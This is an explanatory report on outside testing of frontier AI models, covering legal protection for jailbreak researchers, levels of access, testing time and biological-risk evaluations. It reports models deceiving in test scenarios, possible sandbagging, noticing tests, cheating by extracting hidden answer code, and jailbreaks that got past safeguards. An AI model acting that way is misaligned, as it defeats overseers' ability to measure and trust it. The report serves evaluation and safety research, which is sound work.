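Someone who tests a model without permission may be breaking the developer's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms for popular systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking and let the companies close accounts or sue. Longpre's team knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who showed that its image generator was copying existing work, costing the artist hundreds of dollars. OpenAI often enforced its terms loosely, but researchers could not count on that.

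Computer-misuse law is a more serious threat, though probably a more remote one. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and it is unclear how it applies to someone who only types an adversarial prompt. OpenAI argued in its dispute with the New York Times that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. A test for dangerous biological advice, for instance, may not look like security research.

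Copyright law has become less of a worry for researchers who test AI models. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, and researchers asked for an exemption for AI testing. The Copyright Office refused in October 2024. Suzy Wilson, an official there, said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy considered the ruling a partial win because the Office had made clear that using jailbreak prompts, or opening a new account after a ban, does not by itself violate Section 1201.

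Legal uncertainty can affect research even if nobody sues. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers chose milder topics, shared results only with friends, or delayed publishing. Many also worked on Meta's downloadable Llama models, which they could run without fear of losing an account. If this pattern is common, the most widely used models may get less scrutiny than they should.

### Safe harbours

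A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and follow set rules. Longpre and colleagues want developers to offer both a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a developer would treat the research as authorised access and waive any terms of service that forbid it. Under the technical one, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an appeal, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and leave other people's data alone.

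One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person actually did, which a court could examine afterwards, and that illegal acts would stay illegal. This works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans, because a developer has to decide quickly whether a stranger asking about nerve agents is dangerous. They suggest addressing this by letting universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for them.

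They also insist that the developer should not be the only one to judge whether a researcher acted in good faith, as Anthropic and Meta were under their 2024 policies. A company can't promise researchers immunity from prosecution, so governments would have to help. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made that argument to US policymakers.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors, extended the proposal. According to a summary by Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight Institute at Columbia University, the paper describes how many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several have the same flaw. The paper proposes combining safe harbours with a central system for sharing reports. A prototype, FLARE-AI, appeared in July 2026. Users can prepare a single report for all affected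 companies by filling in as few as six fields, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it.

No leading developer appears to have adopted the full proposal by late 2026. OpenAI came closest early on, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. In January 2026, HackerOne launched a standard Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers and to support them if someone else does. CyberScoop's report on the launch named no frontier developer that had signed up.

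Anthropic's terms for outside reports vary with the subject. Its general disclosure policy covers flaws in its computer systems, and its biological bounty requires an NDA. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without an NDA, publish the report after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened this channel more because of pressure from the US government than because of the severity of the risk.

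The table shows how the main developers handled outside reports of jailbreaks in 2026.

| Developer | Where an outsider can report a jailbreak | Main conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private biological bounty | Application and NDA | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Public safety bounty | Must show a real risk of harm; excludes biology | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Anthropic | Private biological bounty | Application and NDA | Anthropic |
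| Anthropic | Cyber programme for Fable 5 | Open to anyone; no NDA or payment | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form | No guarantee of action | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| SpaceXAI | Safety email address | None stated; one serious report got only an automated reply | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| Meta | None within its vulnerability programme | Programme excludes jailbreaks | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |

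Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak. This may be too strong in the case of Anthropic, which had a public form for such reports in January 2026 but may have withdrawn it by August.

Safe harbours could also help invited testers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes writing one into the contract when outside assessors work within a company, so that they don't soften their conclusions for fear of a lawsuit. But such a clause wouldn't protect a graduate student testing a model through an ordinary account.

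### What outsiders can and cannot test

The public is good at finding failures that anyone can recognise, such as a model revealing private data or obeying instructions hidden in a web page. Large groups also try more tricks, in more languages, than a small team would. Independent researchers have found that some safeguards fail in languages with little training data. Models with downloadable weights suit these researchers especially well, since they can examine the whole model for as long as they like. Social scientists outside the labs can also study persuasion fairly easily, because they can work with volunteers and need no dangerous materials.

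Biological risks are harder for the public to test, because an amateur usually can't judge the answers. Serious cyber tests need realistic networks and a lot of computing power. Another problem is that most of these ways to take part are available only after a model is on sale.

Outsiders also rarely get a helpful-only model, so they usually can't measure what a closed model would do without its safeguards. Longpre and colleagues point out that when a closed system refuses a request, researchers may not be able to tell whether the model declined it or a separate filter blocked it.

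## What access do testers get, and what does each kind let them test?

Invited testers may get much more access than ordinary users, including unreleased versions of the model and a view of its internal calculations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. It also distinguishes three levels of access to the model. Black-box access lets testers send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals or the ability to train it further. White-box access gives testers the whole system.

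### From the public product to the model's reasoning

Some testers get no access before release. They can still test what a customer could get from the finished product, but limits on the number of prompts may leave them with too few results to draw firm conclusions. In 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside tests of its model before release. Government testers can also go without early access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models.

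Testers who get an early checkpoint can find problems in time for the developer to fix them, but their results may not hold for the final model. In 2025 a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that OpenAI was still developing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. The second answer is stronger because testers with both versions can check whether their early results still hold.

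Testing only the final version can come too late, because some dangers, such as a model sabotaging AI research, could arise as soon as a company's own staff start using the model. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, METR pointed out that if it had found such a danger in the model, the best time to act would already have passed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so final tests could not have caught it.

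A helpful-only model avoids refusals, but it isn't always the most capable version. On SecureBio's questions about human pathogens, GPT-5's helpful-only version scored 42.9% and its standard version 53.7%, and the standard version rarely refused to answer. The extra training may have made the helpful-only version less capable, though the two versions also had different dates, so other changes could explain part of the gap. Testing both versions and taking the higher score would be sensible.

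A helpful-only model is also the wrong version for studying how the released model will behave. Apollo found that GPT-5's helpful-only version acted deceptively in 28% of runs in scenarios designed to bring out deception, compared with about 4% for the standard version.

Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can help testers tell whether the model failed a task because it couldn't do it, refused, or was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). METR used another AI model to check the reasoning from 789 of its GPT-5 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that the traces exposed many cases of cheating. METR's staff also read some of the traces themselves and found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and once correctly identified the test.

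A model could still leave the important part of its reasoning unwritten, or behave well because it has noticed the test. METR therefore asked OpenAI about three things that only the company could know: whether training had put direct pressure on GPT-5 to hide its reasoning, whether any internal evidence contradicted METR's results, and whether OpenAI knew of a technique that would make the model perform far better. OpenAI answered no to all three, which made METR more confident in its conclusions, but METR largely had to take the company's word for the answers.

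By June 2026, METR was getting more access, but it still couldn't reliably estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), raw reasoning and updated answers to its questions. But the model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon, at 50% reliability, as 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

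METR considered none of these figures reliable. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it relied more on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared than on its own measurement.

### One question at three levels of access

The GPT-5 tests show how much a conclusion can change with access. SecureBio gave the standard version long written tasks and tasks that required tools, and the model refused every prompt. A tester could conclude from this that someone who directly asks the standard version for technical help with dangerous viruses gets none, but not that GPT-5 is incapable of the work.

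SecureBio then gave the same kinds of task to the helpful-only version. According to OpenAI, this version substantially outperformed experienced people on the tool-using tasks overall. It scored 97.5% on one design task but only 15% on programming a laboratory robot, where people scored 22%. From these results, a tester can conclude that the model has much of the relevant ability and that the safeguards keep users from accessing it, though the model looks weak at laboratory automation.

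Reasoning traces can help show whether that weakness is real, since a model trying to look harmless might fail the robot task on purpose. METR's check for sandbagging makes this less likely, but METR was studying how well the model works on its own, mostly in software, not its knowledge of biology. A tester could reasonably conclude that the low score probably reflects a real limit with the tools provided. To be more confident, someone would have to read the model's reasoning from the robot task itself.

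### Safeguard details, further training and internals

Testers who know how a safeguard works can attack it more efficiently. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content, and the monitoring models' reasoning. UK AISI found several jailbreaks that got past the model's own refusals and one that got past every layer of protection, which OpenAI then began to fix.

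Groups that attacked GPT-5 through its API, the interface that lets other software use a model, had less success. FAR.AI spent 80 hours on it and found no attack that got past every layer of safeguards and still produced good answers. OpenAI also hired 19 people with biology PhDs, who reported 46 possible jailbreaks after about 380 hours. OpenAI judged that only three of these produced specific information of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three.

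UK AISI may have done better because of its skill or the time it had, but its inside knowledge probably helped. That knowledge also makes the result harder to interpret, because UK AISI proved that GPT-5's defences could be bypassed, but not how long a criminal without it would take to find a way. OpenAI argued that someone developing the jailbreak on an ordinary account would have set off many warnings and eventually lost the account.

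Grey-box access can also include the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token, which helps testers measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With the probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely the answer is even if it never appears, but they need to know which answer to look for.

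Testers who can fine-tune a model, or train it further on chosen examples, can see what someone else could turn it into. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because their users can fine-tune them too. Few outside groups could repeat the adversarial training that OpenAI did on gpt-oss, so the company asked for a review of its methodology.

OpenAI sent METR, one of the reviewers, a draft of its paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, an older model it had trained in the same way (METR, 2025). OpenAI would consider only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

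Several of them concerned a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten experts on the other three biology tests, so this one could help decide whether a model reached "High", the lower of the company's two danger levels. An earlier version of the test had overstated models' scores. OpenAI corrected it and retested the models, which improved the evidence even though METR had run no tests itself.

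In its review, METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss or what a well-funded company might do with it. METR asked for the criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but would not share them, so METR couldn't compare the results with them. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's own count adds up to eight, but this discrepancy matters much less than the secret thresholds.

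With white-box access, testers can also study a model's activations (the numbers it produces internally as it works) and its gradients, which show how small changes would affect its output. They can look for internal signs of deception, or alter the activations to bring out behaviour that no prompt has triggered. Researchers have used these methods on downloadable models to uncover harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried them on a closed model, so it is still a reasonable guess, not an established finding, that they would be useful there.

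Stephen Casper and others had argued for deeper access two years earlier, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) summarise the argument in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Testers can try only a limited number of prompts, and their choice of prompts biases the results. They may also misunderstand why a model gave a particular answer if they don't know how it works. Casper and his co-authors therefore wanted auditors to see inside the model and learn about its design and training.

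This argument is much stronger for reassuring results than for alarming ones. Black-box access is enough to prove that a model can break into a test network if it does so during testing, but if it fails, the tester may have used the wrong prompt. A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, could go undetected through any number of ordinary prompts.

Even white-box access covers only the model, not the company's monitoring or internal use of it. Embedded assessments are meant to cover these too. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements for such assessments with four groups in November 2026. Apollo, one of the four, has since complained that OpenAI narrowed its pilot, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

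### The three Access Levels

Developers and testers have no agreed terms for describing access. Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels, partly to clarify the "appropriate" access that an EU code calls for but doesn't define. Each level includes everything in the one below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions and reasoning, with filters on or off | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and lower-risk models |
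| AL2 | Token probabilities, filter responses and fine-tuning | Detailed test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and the filters themselves | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Very large gains, or when the release depends on the results |

Few outsiders get everything listed for AL1, the lowest level. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 business days, which is too short for AL1. UK AISI, however, got detailed information about OpenAI's safeguards, which was closer to AL2. Charnock and colleagues expect such mixtures and say that developers can offer different levels for different kinds of access. They think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for developers today. They had to rely on public descriptions, so private arrangements may be better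 than they appear.

One kind of access often can't replace another. A tester who knows everything about the training data may still need to look inside the model to find a backdoor. Deeper access also takes longer to use, so testers can do little with it if the developer grants it for only three days.

### Time, computing power and practical help

In the best-known complaint about rushed testing, testers of OpenAI's o3 told the Financial Times in April 2025 that they had only days to evaluate it, sometimes less than a week, whereas GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing. One of them called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said automation had made its testing more efficient.

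Some testers had longer. METR evaluated o3 for three weeks, according to The Decoder, so the complaint was probably accurate for some testers but not all. The table shows how long some outside groups had with recent models.

| Model | Tester | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | METR | Three weeks | The Decoder |
| GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | FAR.AI | 80 hours of work over one week | OpenAI |
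| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and UK AISI | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Three days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | Four days to preliminary findings, then a week with updated versions | SecureBio |

These figures are too few, and the testers too different, to show a trend, but none of these groups clearly had 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less mostly have to use tests they already have and can find only the more obvious problems. With more time, they could design tests for the particular model, fix any that break and repeat the important ones. But a long test may delay the release, or the model may change so much during it that the results no longer apply.

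Computing power and usage limits determine how many attempts testers can make. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of o3 had higher limits than paying customers, but not unlimited use. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said it set no limits. The number of attempts can vary widely between testers. Microsoft, a close partner of OpenAI, ran almost a million automated conversations with GPT-5, while people on Gray Swan's arena made 28,367 attempts to get help with biological weapons.

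Engineering help from the developer can make up for some lack of time. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up the harness of Codex, its coding agent, for the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Without such help, testers may spend much of a short testing period building tools that the developer already has, or conclude that a model is weak because a tool was badly connected.

Testers also need to keep their questions confidential. If a developer keeps a copy, the questions could end up in training data and make a later model look more capable than it is. OpenAI offers not to retain testers' data on request, but told the Future of Life Institute that this isn't always technically possible before release.

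### Why developers limit access, and what might help

By default, OpenAI gives testers models and information that it intends to make public or that are ready for use. It provides more, under stricter security, when a test requires it. Developers worry that deeper access could expose valuable secrets or help criminals. A list of known weaknesses in a filter would help an attacker, and a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Some testers also work for several rival developers and might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

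Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert set out these dangers in an Access–Risk Matrix for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including staff from AI companies, through workshops and individual conversations. The matrix covers eight types of access and gives each a rating for every kind of security risk. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, "medium" means it makes the harm meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes only a little. The table gives some of the ratings.

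| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading replies | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
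| Seeing test data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous type of access overall. But they found some risk in every type, including simple prompting, since rivals can collect the model's replies and train a copy on them. So a developer that allows only black-box testing still needs good security.

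The ratings are expert judgements, and the researchers present them as a starting point. Google supported the project, and like other developers it has an interest in how much access testers get. Most of the real incidents they describe did not involve outside testers. The closest is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, after which the whole model appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Meta had given out copies of the model, which a developer can avoid by keeping the model on its own servers.

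Proposed safeguards include having testers run approved experiments through a restricted API or read sensitive documents at the developer's offices. Accounts can expire automatically when the work ends, and logs can record what each tester did. Hurel and colleagues would also limit testers to the access their particular test requires and check their security before they start. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that keep their contents hidden, may eventually let outsiders study a model without exposing the developer's secrets. For now they are awkward to use, and similar privacy tools still don't work well for very large calculations.

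Staff time is another obstacle, because someone at the company has to prepare the access, answer questions and watch for misuse, often just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate with testers and adopting standard terms instead of negotiating each round of testing from scratch. This would leave more time for testing. But a developer would usually still have to finish the model earlier or release it later to give testers a full 20 business days with something close to the final model.

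## How do outside experts test for biological risk?

Biological testing is meant to show whether a model would bring someone materially closer to causing mass harm, which depends on that person's expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic each set a lower threshold for helping novices with known threats and a higher one for helping trained people with new threats. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. Anthropic once described its higher threshold as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons programme. Anthropic compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2023, so a model could count as a big help even if it is hardly better than its predecessor.

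In 2026 both companies treated their strongest models as past the lower threshold but short of the higher one. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The hardest decisions now depend on how much models help experts, but the largest published trials have studied novices.

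Testers can ask a model a fixed set of questions, have experts probe it, compare plans that people write with and without it, or watch people do laboratory work. Each method is more realistic and more expensive than the one before. Anthropic ran its automated tests on several snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview, but it ran expert probing and trials on a single early helpful-only version because they take longer.

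### Question sets

The best-known question set is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, such as working out why an experiment failed. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed them. According to OpenAI, each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements about it. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing on a question with five statements would be right about 3% of the time.

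Experts find the test hard too. They averaged 22.1%, and a score of about 31% was enough to beat nearly four-fifths of them. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A year later, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done.

| Model | VCT score | Source |
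|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | Anthropic |

The order near the bottom of this table means very little. SecureBio's figure for Astra leaves out the questions that the model refused. OpenAI ran the questions itself and got 55.8%, or 63.1% if it counted every refusal as a correct answer. Mythos 5 scored below Opus 5 on Anthropic's old software for running the test, but above it after Anthropic updated the software. Still, every model in the table scores more than twice the experts' average with any scoring method.

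A high VCT score shows that a model has useful knowledge, but not that a person could use that knowledge to cause harm. SecureBio left overtly hazardous material out of the questions, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that the test does not measure "end-to-end biological misuse capability". Experts wrote the questions, using technical terms that a novice might not know to put in a prompt.

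SecureBio also has harder and more dangerous question sets. One covers work with particular human pathogens that worry biosecurity experts. Another, World-Class Biology, has 96 open questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Newer models don't always do better on these sets. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 61.6% on World-Class Biology, compared with 67.6% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

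OpenAI combines the virology questions with three other tests to decide whether a model could help a novice. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four, but one pass depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. On 60 questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn by doing the work, Astra scored 63%, well below the experts' 80%. Counting refusals as correct answers raised its score to 90%. This is a cautious way to score a model that refuses a lot, but it means Astra passed because OpenAI couldn't rule out that it knew the answers it refused to give. OpenAI may retire this test and one other because models now score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them.

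Other tests give the model tools and a longer task, such as designing proteins or writing code for a laboratory robot. In one, the model rebuilds published biological AI software from the papers that describe it. The helpful-only version of Astra recovered 83% of the original performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. These tests are closer to real research, but their automatic scoring can be wrong. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether a model can evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, because the scoring might reject a valid approach and accept a design that would never work in a living cell.

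Refusals can mislead testers too. In SecureBio's longer tasks, GPT-5.5's responses sometimes began with a refusal and a safer alternative, then gave much of the original answer anyway. On one planning task, the model stated a refusal in every run but still scored points. A tester who counted only refusals would have overestimated the safeguards.

SecureBio measures refusals separately with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that experts sorted into those a model should answer and those it should refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

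### Expert probing

Experts can follow up on a surprising answer, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow. Anthropic's 2023 project with biosecurity specialists was an early example of this kind of testing, and developers have since made it more structured.

For ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product that could browse the web and use software, OpenAI asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only model. They tried potentially dangerous tasks, then completed a survey on whom the model would help and how well it had done, rating its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. The model answered questions about as well as a specialist but was less reliable when it had to use tools.

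The experts thought the model would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because these people already had laboratory experience and judgement. The model's mistakes could still set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts were most worried about a resourceful novice who was willing to keep trying. OpenAI used a similar panel for GPT-5.

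Two other groups examined ChatGPT Agent and formed different impressions. Signature Science, which does national security work in the life sciences, found that the model summarised published research well but gave no significant help in designing new, feasible threats. SecureBio was more concerned after two of its virologists spent about ten hours with the model and found that it could combine background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in one reply. The groups were largely answering different questions, since Signature Science was looking for new weapons and SecureBio was also looking at easier access to existing knowledge.

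Anthropic asks its experts for numerical ratings. More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview on scenarios considerably worse than COVID-19 or, for chemical weapons, worse than any known terrorist attack. They rated uplift from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few people in the world could offer). They also rated the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3. Anthropic had decided that the model might plausibly have reached its higher threshold if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, rated uplift at 4.

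The model's median score was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time, and only two biologists gave it a 3. The experts said it could compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session. But it tended to favour complicated designs over simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and built on bad ideas without challenging them.

Several of the experts noticed that the model seemed most helpful on subjects they knew least about. One of them pointed out that people are also worst at spotting errors in those subjects. This is a general weakness of expert probing, since a virologist may overrate a model's advice on engineering, and an engineer may overrate its advice on virology. A panel with overlapping specialties would help, because a second expert could check the advice that impressed the first.

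Anthropic tested the value of expertise more directly with Mythos 5.1 by giving the same task to teams that included plant disease specialists and teams of general microbiologists, with the same graders for both. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The comparison is weak because it included only five teams, but it suggests that a trained scientist can use a model to work well outside their own field. This ability may matter more for real-world risk than whether the model can teach a beginner.

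### Trials on paper

In an uplift trial, researchers give similar people the same task and let only some of them use the model. RAND and OpenAI published early studies of this kind in 2024. The studies covered planning and finding information, but not laboratory work.

Anthropic has run several human uplift trials. In one from 2025, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with a trial like this.

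In 2026 Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on a harder task. PhD biologists with no weapons background had 16 hours to write a full protocol for recreating a difficult virus. The rubric included 18 critical errors, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Opus 4.6, and did significantly better than those who had only the internet. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider fewer than 1.8 errors notable. No participant produced a complete protocol.

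The groups were small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and six using only the internet. Conditions also varied between trials. People using Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial made fewer errors than those using the newer Opus 4.6, but they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols without a human participant. These averaged 4.0 errors, about the same as the biologists' protocols, so the biologists may have added little to what the model could do alone.

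Another Anthropic trial came closer to the expert threshold. Ten PhD biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts judged that no plan both depended heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. The trial had no control group, so the experts had to estimate how much the model had helped.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with language models and the internet outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, including some from the VCT, over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computer tasks.

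This shows that a novice can get expert-level answers from a model, which researchers couldn't take for granted. But a participant in a written test can hand in the model's answer unchanged, while someone in a laboratory has to understand the advice, carry it out and notice when it is wrong.

### A trial in the laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the largest public test of this difference in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The group recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

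The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions, over eight weeks, on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus as a stand-in. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

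Only four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, and succeeded about six days sooner. This difference just missed statistical significance in the full sample but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session.

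So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. They calculated afterwards that if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

They therefore also pooled the results across all the tasks, and estimated that someone with a model would succeed at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as often as someone without one. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so access to a model could plausibly have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. They did this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison. But the model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, which supports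 the idea that models gave some help. Together, these results suggest that models from mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, and that a very large effect is unlikely.

Participants with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the study, those with models came to think they were less useful, while those without grew more confident that a model would have helped. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells.

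One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a beginner can pick up more easily from a video than from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which is that the models often gave bad advice. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one part of the DNA task, where people had to choose materials and a method before starting bench work.

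The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, and 12 of them finished the task. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The lower rate had made hands-on skill look like the problem.

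This weakens the case that a lack of laboratory skill is a reliable barrier, although some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues checked no longer made several of the same mistakes and handled badly written questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If so, the modest gains in growing cells deserve more attention than the failures on the harder tasks.

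### Why the results differ

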